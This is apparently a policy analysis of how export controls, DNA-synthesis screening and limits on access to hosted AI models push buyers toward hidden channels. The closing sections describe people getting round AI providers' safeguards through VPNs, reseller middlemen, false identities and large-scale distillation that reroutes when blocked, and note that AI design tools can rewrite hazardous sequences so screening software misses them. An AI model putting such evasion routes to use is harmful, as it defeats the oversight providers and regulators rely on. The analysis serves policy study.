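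The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave a timeline of the Megaspeed investigation in a joint statement on 16 November. Commerce began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Megaspeed says that its business is lawful. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Singapore's police found insufficient evidence of false declarations by Megaspeed's former chief executive, although they warned her for playing down her role in the company. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

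Other evidence is suspicious but inconclusive. A letter published by Senator Cotton's office in October 2025 describes a report of nearly empty offices and of a Malaysian data centre where American officials found controlled chips still in their boxes. Those chips had not reached China, though they might have been waiting to go there. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, says that Megaspeed's owners "may have ties" to China. In November 2026 Megaspeed announced an audit of its inventory, which could resolve the question if outsiders check the chips themselves and not just the labels.

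| Case | H100-equivalents in question | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | Up to 141,000 | One guilty plea, one defendant denies the charges, one fugitive |
| Megaspeed | Up to 111,000 | Open criminal investigation |
| Singapore server fraud | About 15,600 | Three men charged in 2025, final destination not established |
| Sellers who spoke to journalists | About 9,200 | Reported in the press |
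| Hao Global | 1,776 | Admitted in a plea deal |
| ALX Solutions, California | About 1,600 | Alleged |

Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) reports that the Singapore case began with an anonymous tip, not an American request. Fortune (2025) later reported that Singapore's government said the servers had gone on to Malaysia but did not know where they ended up. The table does not include newer cases, such as the charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers reported in Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be more than 7,000 chips.

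Enforcement has increased. The joint statement reports 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration. Fortune (2026) reports a total of nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures within 12 months for smuggling semiconductor technology to China, but more than half came from one company that had shipped chipmaking equipment, not AI chips.

### Estimating how many chips reached China

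The known cases in Epoch's database add up to 282,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for 89% of this. If Megaspeed diverted nothing and the Super Micro defendants diverted only the $510 million for which prosecutors gave dates, the total would be about 59,000.

Epoch accounts for these doubts with a simulation that repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity and records the spread of the results. It assumes that $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China in the Super Micro case, and zero to 50,000 chips in the Megaspeed case. It then applies a general discount for inaccurate reports, with a median accuracy of 80%, and divides by the detection rate. A simplified calculation using the midpoints of both ranges gives nearly the same answer.

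| Step | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Known cases as alleged | 282,000 |
| With midpoints for Super Micro and Megaspeed | 191,000 |
| After the 80% accuracy discount | 153,000 |
| Total if 80% of smuggling has come to light | 191,000 |
| Total if 25% has come to light | 612,000 |
| Total if 10% has come to light | 1,530,000 |

The simulation's median is 530,000, with a 90% chance that the true number is between 180,000 and 1.6 million. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which Epoch did not measure. Epoch chose a median rate of about 25%, partly by analogy with the detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It gives the range as 10–80% in the main text but 10–60% in a note.

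Epoch reasonably argues that chip smuggling is detected at a higher rate than drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can go back through old orders and find shipments they missed. But these discoveries come too late to stop the chips, and Epoch's database leaves out attempts that are known to have failed. A detection rate of 25% therefore does not mean that the authorities prevented a quarter of the harm.

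Epoch's second estimate starts from the number of sellers in China. Selling controlled chips is legal there, so sellers advertise openly. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops a month later. Epoch assumes there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, each moving between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. If 75 sellers each sold 1,600 chips, they would have sold 120,000. Epoch thinks that sellers like these handle about 82% of the trade and that buyers arrange the rest themselves, so the total would be about 146,000 chips.

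For 2024 and 2025 together, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch then averages the results of the two simulations, with more weight on the cases of diversion, and gets a median of 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined median is higher than the weighted average of the two medians because a few very large simulated values raise it.

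The known cases equal about a quarter of the computing power that China bought legally or made itself, which implies that the legal and domestic total was roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips would then make up the following share of China's computing power:

| | Smuggled | Share of China's total |
|---|---|---|
| Low estimate | 290,000 | 19% |
| Median | 660,000 | 35% |
| High estimate | 1.6 million | 57% |

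The two methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because several cases appear in both. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of smuggled chips were sold in China between April and July 2025, and some of these may have been in the Super Micro servers. If investigators could match the serial numbers of chips on sale to those from known diversion cases, they could measure the detection rate directly, as in the capture-recapture example. If half of the chips on sale came from known cases, for instance, the detection rate would be about 50%, and the total would be much closer to Epoch's low estimate.

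### Earlier estimates and stronger chips

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made an earlier estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Its median for 2024 was about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggling supplied about 10% of the computing power that China acquired for training AI models that year. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claims implied a stock equal to about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS warns that this figure is probably unreliable.

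An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter, extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. Epoch compares all three.

| | Earlier estimate, chips | Epoch, chips | Earlier estimate, H100-equivalents | Epoch, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (CNAS) | 136,000 | 169,000 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 (ChinaTalk) | 216,000 | 280,000 | 312,000 | 480,000 |

These results support one another less than they appear to, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch took much of its model of Chinese sellers from CNAS. An error in the number of chips a typical dealer sells would affect all three.

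According to Epoch, the number of smuggled chips rose by 66% from 2024 to 2025, but their total computing power tripled. The average smuggled chip went from about 0.9 to 1.7 H100-equivalents. This resembles the iron law of prohibition, and smugglers' costs could partly explain it, because hiding a server costs roughly the same whatever chips are inside. But Nvidia's legal customers were also switching to its new Blackwell chips in 2025, just as legal cannabis became stronger, so smuggled chips would have improved even if hiding them had cost nothing.

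### How much computing power the controls denied China

Smugglers charge more than legal sellers, so Chinese companies that buy from them get fewer chips for the same money. Epoch puts black-market prices at up to 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one case, servers worth about $50 million sold for $103 million, but in another, servers worth $180 million sold for $230 million, a premium of only 28%.

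Buyers of the legal H20 also got less for their money. China spent $18 billion on H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, or roughly $82,000 per H100-equivalent. The Super Micro servers cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, and those in the Singapore case about $25,000. At those prices, $18 billion would have bought between 720,000 and 1 million H100-equivalents.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what the controls achieved by the end of 2025, if Chinese companies had spent the same amount of money without them:

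| | Actual, H100-equivalents | Without controls |
|---|---|---|
| Bought with the H20 money | 220,000 | 720,000 – 1.0 million |
| Bought with the smuggling money | 660,000 | 990,000 – 1.3 million |
| Other legal and domestic chips | 980,000 | 980,000 |
| Total | 1.9 million | 2.7 – 3.3 million |

By this calculation, the controls cut China's computing power by 30% to 45%. Smuggling replaced between a third and just under half of the legal purchases they prevented. That is much more displacement than in the British gas case, but well short of complete.

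The calculation could be wrong in either direction. Chinese companies might have spent more on chips if they could have bought the best ones legally. But H100-equivalents measure only computing speed, and the H20 is more useful for running trained models than its speed suggests because it has plenty of fast memory. The table also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rented abroad. If smuggling was near Epoch's high estimate, the controls reduced China's total by less than the calculation suggests.

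A September 2024 Financial Times article, cited by CNAS, reported that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. The lower price is hard to reconcile with a severe shortage, though weak demand from Chinese customers could also have contributed to it.

The best Chinese models nevertheless trail American ones by only months, which sceptics take as evidence that the controls have failed. The comparison is imperfect because American companies keep some of their strongest models to themselves, and Chinese developers can train on the outputs of American models. No one knows how large the gap would be without the controls. Computing power also determines how many people can use a model, which a comparison of the best models does not capture.

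### What Nvidia and the supporters of controls argue

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025. He argued that they had encouraged China to develop its own chips and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. He also said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. According to American prosecutors, $510 million worth of servers had gone to China in the preceding weeks, though Huang may not have known this. In late 2024 Nvidia had reportedly asked Super Micro and Dell to check that customers in Southeast Asia still had their servers. By November 2026 members of Congress and state officials were asking whether Nvidia itself had skirted the rules, according to CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* (2026).

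The argument about domestic chips is plausible, since a company that cannot buy from Nvidia has more reason to buy from Huawei. But Chinese chips were a poor substitute when Huang spoke. CNAS found that Chinese developers had trained only 2 of 22 notable models on domestic chips. Chinese chip designers also depended on foreign factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, came under investigation for its part in making chips for Huawei. China's government restricted H20 imports after the United States allowed their sale again, so it seems to want domestic chips whatever the American rules are. Relaxing the controls might therefore win back fewer customers than Nvidia hopes.

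Supporters answer that the controls need better enforcement. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) for ending loopholes that China had used for years. CNAS blames much of the smuggling on underfunded enforcement. It estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while BIS had $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls. CNAS recommends a larger budget, rewards for whistleblowers and chips with location verification.

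C4ADS's findings suggest that ordinary records miss a lot of smuggling. Its investigators found 50 shipments that traders had diverted to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth $13.4 million, about 0.5 per cent of the purchases in the Super Micro case. India is not one of the five countries that BIS added in November 2026, so traders already have a route the new licences do not cover.

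Secrecy probably adds little to the danger from chips inside China. Before the controls, the American government could count the chips that Nvidia sold there, but it could not inspect how buyers used them or take them back. A hidden chip is therefore not much worse for the United States than a visible one, so *k* in the break-even calculation is close to 1. The controls would then backfire only if they left China with more computing power in total, which could happen in the long run if they helped Huawei catch up with Nvidia.

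### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them, by renting time in a data centre in another country. Until November 2026 this was generally legal, subject to sanctions-list checks and restrictions on how they used the chips. Epoch's estimate excludes these rentals, so the total displacement from Chinese data centres was larger than the smuggling figures show, though the rentals were not underground.

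Rented chips are easier to control than smuggled ones because the data centre's owner knows who pays, can measure how much computing power they use and can cut them off. *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China*, an article by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim listed by CNAS, argues for renting. However, the American government did not automatically learn what the owners knew, and customers could train the same models on rented chips as on their own.

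The November rule restricts large rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already exceeded it have 90 days, from 19 November 2026 to 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The requirement does not apply to systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products or posts.

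A limit of this kind gives customers a reason to split their orders. BIS anticipated this and adds together data centres that are linked to work as one. A company could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers, which would be inconvenient for training one large model but adequate for running many copies of a finished one. It could also rent through a front company, as the buyers in the Super Micro case allegedly did. The rule requires data centres to investigate who owns their customers, but if the documents are false, they will have the same difficulty as Super Micro's compliance team.

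The critics' argument is more persuasive for rented chips than for chips inside China. Whoever rents out a chip can see it and switch it off, so the rule would sacrifice useful oversight if it led open customers to hide. That depends on how BIS uses the licences. It will review applications case by case, and an approved data centre could continue to serve Chinese companies under closer supervision than before. If BIS refuses nearly all applications, Chinese companies will have more reason to smuggle chips or hide behind other customers.

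### Whether legal sales reduce smuggling

If smuggling is a response to the controls, it should fall when the United States allows legal sales. Nvidia's H20 chip could have tested this, because the United States restricted sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. Epoch reports that black-market demand seemed to fall at first. But China then restricted H20 imports, legal sales did not resume, and Epoch could not tell whether smuggling recovered.

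The timing also makes the cause of any decline uncertain. American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed in June 2025, a month before the H20 restriction ended. According to the letter from Senator Cotton's office, Megaspeed stopped ordering from Nvidia once officials in the region began to crack down that summer. But Nvidia had put the company on its "no sell" list in June, so Megaspeed may have stopped because it could no longer buy from Nvidia.

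The increase in smuggling during the H20 restriction is hard to measure. The Financial Times reported $1 billion in sales over roughly three months, which Epoch converts to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's own estimate for the last quarter of 2024, before the restriction, is about 52,000. The newspaper counted only the sales it could trace, so the true number was probably higher, but its figure alone does not show a rise. The chip most in demand was the B200, which is far more powerful than the H20 and stayed illegal throughout, so buyers who wanted it had little reason to stop buying smuggled chips when the H20 became legal again.

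The H200 policy of January 2026 is a better test because it covers chips that people were smuggling. Epoch estimates that about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s. By 2025 roughly half were newer Blackwell chips, which are still too powerful to qualify for a license. Licensed H200s could therefore compete with at most about half of the smuggled chips, and with fewer as buyers move to newer models.

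Exporters cannot get H200 licences for prohibited military users, so the customers that the controls are mainly meant to stop would stay on the black market even if commercial buyers left it. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, and that most of these institutions had ties to the government and the defence industry. Epoch's estimate ends in December 2025, a few weeks before the H200 policy began, so it does not show whether commercial buyers have left the black market.

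## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A biologist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a supplier, which makes the DNA chemically and ships it. Governments have begun to write rules that require the supplier to check the order and the customer first. Unlike the chip controls, these rules would leave nearly every purchase legal, so only buyers who expect to fail the check have a reason to go elsewhere.

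### Why DNA is a hazardous input

A piece of DNA from a dangerous virus is generally harmless by itself, but a skilled person could use such pieces to rebuild the virus, as EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) explains. Scientists built the poliovirus from scratch in 2002. The DNA cost them $300,000, and the equivalent would now cost less than $1,000, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The paper was written by staff of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds some of the screening projects it recommends.

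An assessment of more than 200 other points at which someone could obstruct a biological attack, from pipettes to safety cabinets, found none as promising as DNA orders. Most laboratory supplies have substitutes. Hobbyists, for example, already make their own growth medium for bacteria. An order for laboratory supplies also reveals little about the buyer's purpose, whereas a DNA order includes the sequence itself. Long, accurate DNA is also hard to make, so only about 200 companies worldwide sell it in gene-length pieces.

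### What suppliers check

Suppliers use software to compare each order with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. Free programs do this well enough that, in IFP's view, no supplier can credibly call screening too expensive.

The know-your-customer check costs more. Staff look up the customer's employer and publications and search sanctions lists. A study that IFP cites put the cost at $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance. A gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210, so for a customer who orders once, the human check adds 7% to 20% to the cost of the order, and the AI-assisted check adds less than 2%.

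Suppliers began to organise their checks after a Guardian reporter had a segment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat in 2006. Five large companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening procedure. Its members now include companies in the United States, Europe, the United Kingdom and China. Many of the largest suppliers screen voluntarily, according to the open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, which researchers, technology executives and former officials published in June 2026.

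Other suppliers have little commercial reason to follow them, because they would pay for the checks while everyone else benefited, and there is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. Suppliers also lack an agreed list of what to flag. An industry consortium has classified more than 1.1 million sequences, but as of June 2026 no government had issued a sufficiently detailed standard.

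### What the audits found

Auditors test screening by placing orders that a careful supplier should question. A 2025 study found that many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks. Its methods were controversial, but IFP reports that several unpublished audits support the general finding. One was EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, which used customers and sequences with different levels of risk. Some companies that claimed to screen orders did so badly.

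The auditors kept the results private to avoid exposing weak suppliers. This is sensible, but outsiders must rely on a summary by people who helped with one of the audits and want screening to become compulsory. The audits also cannot show displacement, because the auditors found that a buyer could already obtain suspicious DNA without much trouble, so there was little restriction yet to avoid.

Another 2025 study, in *Science*, tested the screening software rather than the companies and found that AI tools for designing proteins could rewrite dangerous sequences so that the software missed them. The software's developers then repaired their programs. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) tested four of the repaired programs on fragments of such rewritten sequences. Two reliably detected even short fragments, and upgraded versions of the other two did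 better than the versions first tested.

A disguised sequence may also fail to produce a working toxin. In laboratory tests on a few harmless proteins, the rewritten versions did not reliably keep their function. IFP therefore considers disguised sequences a less urgent problem than suppliers that do not screen at all. By November, colleagues of the IFP writers were more worried. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) warn that AI agents may have made many current screening procedures inadequate without further repairs.

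### The law in late 2026

The US government published voluntary screening guidance in 2010. In April 2024 it told researchers with federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers that screened orders, though a supplier's own declaration was enough. On 5 May 2025 an executive order directed agencies to revise or replace this framework. The health department's ASPR page, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, then carried a notice that a new version was coming. The new version took 18 months, although the order allowed only three.

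The replacement, issued on 5 November 2026, is stricter. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, describes its terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Federally funded researchers must buy DNA and DNA-making machines from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify customers, report suspicious orders, keep records for at least eight years and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

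It does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A Senate bill, announced in February in *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026), would extend mandatory screening to suppliers in general. The bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would have the Commerce Department write the rules. Fines for organisations could reach $750,000, according to PolicyRisk's summary (2026). The House has a similar bill. Neither had become law by mid-November, and NTI now hopes for a combined version early in the next Congress.

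The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025) proposes common EU rules, on the grounds that missing or conflicting national rules weaken prevention. IQVIA's *The EU's Biotech Act proposal* (2026) explains that suppliers would have to establish who their customers are and why they need a risky product. White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* adds that the duties would extend to laboratory machines that make DNA. In June 2026 the EU's member governments agreed their position on a companion directive about modified micro-organisms and organ processing, according to the Cyprus News Agency's *Το Συμβούλιο ΕΕ υιοθέτησε διαπραγματευτική θέση για Οδηγία Ευρωπαϊκής Πράξης για Βιοτεχνολογία* (2026). That directive does not include the screening duty, which is in the main regulation.

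| | Share of gene-length suppliers | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| China | 33% | Leading suppliers have taken voluntary steps |
| United States | 25% | Mandatory for purchases with federal research money, in full from October 2027 |
| European Union | 11% | Proposed regulation |
| United Kingdom | Part of the remaining 31% | The government has named mandatory screening a priority |

IFP describes voluntary steps by suppliers in China but no legal duty to screen. It also cites an estimate that every £1 spent on mandatory screening in the United Kingdom would save society £3.50 by preventing pandemics. Any such estimate depends on how many attackers screening would stop, which nobody has observed.

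### Suppliers and countries without rules

A buyer whose order is refused can try another company, but IFP argues that one supplier that does not screen is not enough to defeat the whole system. In its model, some buyers identify such a supplier, while others choose a supplier at random and risk being caught.

A simplified version shows what the argument depends on. Suppose that the buyer cannot tell which suppliers screen and picks at random, and that those that screen catch 90% of dangerous orders. If 80% of suppliers screen, the chance of a refusal, *r*, is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. Let *s* be the chance that a refusal ends the attempt, because the police step in or the buyer gives up. If the buyer otherwise keeps trying, the chance of eventually getting the DNA is

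(1 − *r*) / (1 − *r*(1 − *s*)).

| Suppliers that screen | No refusal ends the attempt | Half of refusals do | Every refusal does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 90% | 82% |
| 40% | 100% | 78% | 64% |
| 60% | 100% | 63% | 46% |
| 80% | 100% | 44% | 28% |

If refusals have no consequences, screening only delays a persistent buyer, however many suppliers take part. In IFP's full model, which also varies how many would-be attackers never try, low coverage brings little benefit, but the benefit grows rapidly above 50–60%. IFP recommends a target of 80%. All these numbers rest on assumptions about attackers because there are no known cases to estimate them from.

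The United States and the EU together have only 36% of suppliers, so laws there alone would fall well short of the target. Adding China raises the share to 69%, but reaching the target would still require screening by about a third of the suppliers in all other countries. These percentages count companies rather than sales, which is more useful for assessing displacement because a determined buyer needs only one willing seller, however small.

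The table leaves out buyers who can identify the suppliers that don't screen. IFP's full model includes these buyers, and screening fails in that model if the suppliers that don't screen are easy to find. IFP therefore opposes public lists of the suppliers that do screen. But American researchers have to know which suppliers are certified, so the new policy makes the others somewhat easier to identify. A law that covered every supplier in the country would not have this problem, because nobody would need to tell certified suppliers from the rest.

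There is some evidence of movement in the opposite direction. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had started using better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects access to the American market to spread screening abroad in the same way. This would be a diffusion of benefits, though one company is not much evidence for it.

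### Machines in the buyer's own laboratory

DNA synthesis is most likely to move underground through benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA on the spot, because no outside company has to see the order. Few laboratories have these machines, and most gene-length DNA still comes from commercial suppliers, but the machines are improving. Rossa (2026), in *Reagent Supply-Chain Structure for Benchtop DNA Synthesizers*, cites forecasts that within two to five years they will be able to assemble DNA as long as a viral genome.

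The new American policy requires DNA synthesizers to refuse any job that approved screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* argues that cryptography makes screening possible even without an internet connection. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rule covers only new machines. The rule encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but does not require them to, according to Wang (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*.

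DNA synthesis machines also need regular supplies of chemicals. Rossa surveyed eleven families of machines from nine manufacturers and concluded that those that let users with little skill make longer DNA depend on proprietary supplies. If so, manufacturers could keep checking their customers long after the sale. Rossa's paper is short and has only one author, but the proposal is easy to investigate while there are few machines. According to Monrad and colleagues, apparently nobody works full-time on securing these machines.

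### Whether buyers have the skill to switch

Supporters of screening can argue that few people have the skill to get around it. In a trial that Sentinel Bio co-funded, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to building a virus. Those with access to AI models from mid-2025 did not perform substantially better on the full set of tasks, although they did better on 16 of the 17 tasks. IFP thinks this will probably be the last such trial to find no substantial benefit. Christine Wormuth of NTI writes that AI already outperforms many virologists on questions about laboratory technique.

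The trial shows that building a virus was hard for novices, even with mid-2025 AI. Switching suppliers takes no more laboratory skill than placing the first order, so the trial does not show that switching is hard. Lack of skill is a better reason to expect that few buyers will turn to making DNA on their own machines, at least while the machines need expert handling. The result also does not apply to trained biologists, who could do the most harm with the DNA and are the best able to find another source.

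Experts may not need synthetic DNA. Gronvall notes that there are many other ways to alter an organism's genes, and IFP considers controlling access to live pathogens comparably important. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, still expects the American policy to make misuse harder and hopes it will lead companies to screen all their customers.

### A refused order as a warning

A supplier that refuses an order also knows who placed it and which sequence they wanted, and can tell the police before that person finds another source. Without screening, the supplier may ship dangerous DNA without anyone noticing. Records of completed orders could also help investigators trace an attack. The open letter argues that knowing they could be traced deters people from misusing DNA.

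IFP compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in the American cities that adopted it, even though fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves could not tell which cars had one. The comparison is encouraging, but it may overstate how well screening deters attacks. A car thief steals repeatedly and will eventually take a car with a transmitter, whereas someone planning an attack may need to get the DNA only once.

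A buyer who responds to a screening rule by moving to a company that does not screen is usually no harder to detect than before, since most companies might not have checked orders before the rule either. Visibility is lost only if the first company would have kept records and the second does not. Buying a DNA synthesizer is worse, because the buyer could then make DNA without ordering it from an outside company.

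A warning is useful only if someone acts on it, and Western governments watched Khan's purchases for decades without stopping him. The 2024 framework already asked suppliers to report suspicious orders. Under the new policy, the operators of screening software will also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. But Monrad and colleagues say they are still looking to develop ways to pass such warnings to the police. Investigators will also have to sort through many innocent orders, since vaccine researchers need DNA from dangerous viruses too.

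Funding may also be short. NIST has to write the standards, test the software and audit suppliers, and its duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Wang reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that the money is certain.

### What nobody has measured

No one has measured displacement in this market, because there are no known attackers to follow and mandatory screening has barely begun. Researchers can measure only how easy displacement would be. Auditors could place the same test orders before and after October 2027, with certified and uncertified suppliers in several countries, to see whether the gaps in screening close or merely become more concentrated. Sales of benchtop machines to buyers outside established laboratories would be another sign of displacement, though most of those buyers would probably be start-ups and hobbyists.

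Even a successful policy might work only for a limited time, as controls on methamphetamine ingredients did. IFP presents screening as a way to gain time for vaccines, protective equipment and other defences. Monrad and colleagues accept that screening may become less reliable than they once hoped, and say they would give it lower priority if that happened.

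## Limits on who may use powerful AI models

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers and lets customers use it over the internet can check every request, refuse some and close an account at any time, whereas a company that sells synthetic DNA can't monitor how it is used after delivery. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer their strongest models only as hosted services. They also limit who may use these models, which gives the people they shut out a reason to look for services and models that nobody monitors.

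### Blocked countries and restricted versions

Anthropic does not offer its Claude models in China. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes how the company has tightened this block. Since September 2025 it has refused service to any organisation majority-owned by companies from a blocked country, wherever the organisation operates. In April 2026 it began asking some users for a photo ID and a live selfie.

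Other limits depend on the model. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave only a handful of organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, because it thought no existing safeguards were good enough. Less than three months later it released a public model of the same class, Fable 5, with new safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

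Three days after that release, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for everyone, as Kahn (2026) reported. The government lifted the order on 30 June.

The latest versions of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos date from 9 November 2026. Both are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, but its safeguards pass many questions about hacking and biology to weaker models. Organisations that do security or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos, which answers more of these questions.

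Fable's safeguards depend on what the user asks, so they still apply to someone who gets past a regional block with a false identity. Only the extra abilities of Mythos depend on an identity check, and Anthropic has far fewer Mythos customers to check.

Anthropic stores conversations with both models for 30 days by default to monitor them for misuse. However, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, some approved security teams already had an agreement under which the company stores nothing. They can keep that agreement until Anthropic can monitor data on customers' own systems. For now, Anthropic therefore keeps fewer records on some of its least restricted customers than on most ordinary ones.

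### What OpenAI saw of a Russian campaign

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) provides the best recent evidence that hosted models make misuse visible. It describes a Russian and an Iranian propaganda campaign whose operators used ChatGPT. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, so the Russian operators used VPNs, which hide a user's location. They mainly asked ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

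Russian operators used ChatGPT to write reports on their influence campaign, which gave OpenAI an inside view of it, including a fake research centre in Latin America. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, writes that the reports gave information about activities not previously attributed to Russia. OpenAI closed the accounts and informed the authorities. If the Russians had written the same reports with a model on their own computers, OpenAI would not have seen them.

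This partly supports the critics of access limits. The regional block failed to keep the Russians out, but it did not hide them from OpenAI. Once OpenAI closed their accounts, it could no longer see the campaign, and the closures may not have hindered the campaign much. Local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, had produced much of the centre's published material themselves, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Public exposure probably damaged the campaign more than losing ChatGPT did.

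Nobody knows how many similar campaigns OpenAI missed. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a US Senate committee that the leading American companies detect, prevent and report misuse "with mixed success". Stricter checks would catch more of it, but would also make the products harder for everyone else to use.

### Where blocked users go

Chinese users who cannot open a Claude account can buy access from a middleman, who passes their requests to Anthropic. Qian found that every new check led to a new business for getting around it. The customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI companies. When Anthropic closes a middleman's accounts, a replacement can be running within hours. Anthropic sees the middleman's address, not the customer's, so it may notice a dangerous request but be unable to tell the police who made it.

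Smugglers charge more than the official price for AI chips, but these middlemen usually charge 70–90% less than Anthropic, partly because they split a single subscription among several people. Some may also sell records of their customers' conversations, though Qian could not verify how common this is.

Researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, audited 17 middlemen who sell access to AI models and found that many secretly substituted other models for the ones they advertised. A service sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with 84% for the real model. Some people who appear to have got around the restrictions are therefore using a weaker model without knowing it.

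Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, concludes that this market will adapt to anything short of an outright ban. The evidence makes that plausible for people willing to pay. But Qian relied partly on informal conversations with people in the trade, and buyers who gave up would not appear in such a study. No one seems to have followed a group of banned users to see how many stopped, how many came back under another name and how many switched to another model. A provider could estimate how many came back by looking for new accounts that resemble the closed ones.

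### Learning from a model's answers

Blocked companies can also use an American model to improve their own through distillation, which involves collecting a strong model's answers and training a weaker model to imitate them. The technique is legal and common, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models.

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies say that operators switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. They say the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but do not say it directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusations an attack on China's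 AI development.

Anthropic has published figures for two sets of campaigns. The February figures come from Caixin Global (2026) and the June figures from Uren.

| Accusation | Companies | Exchanges with Claude | False accounts | Exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
| June 2026 | Operators linked to Alibaba | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 | About 1,150 |

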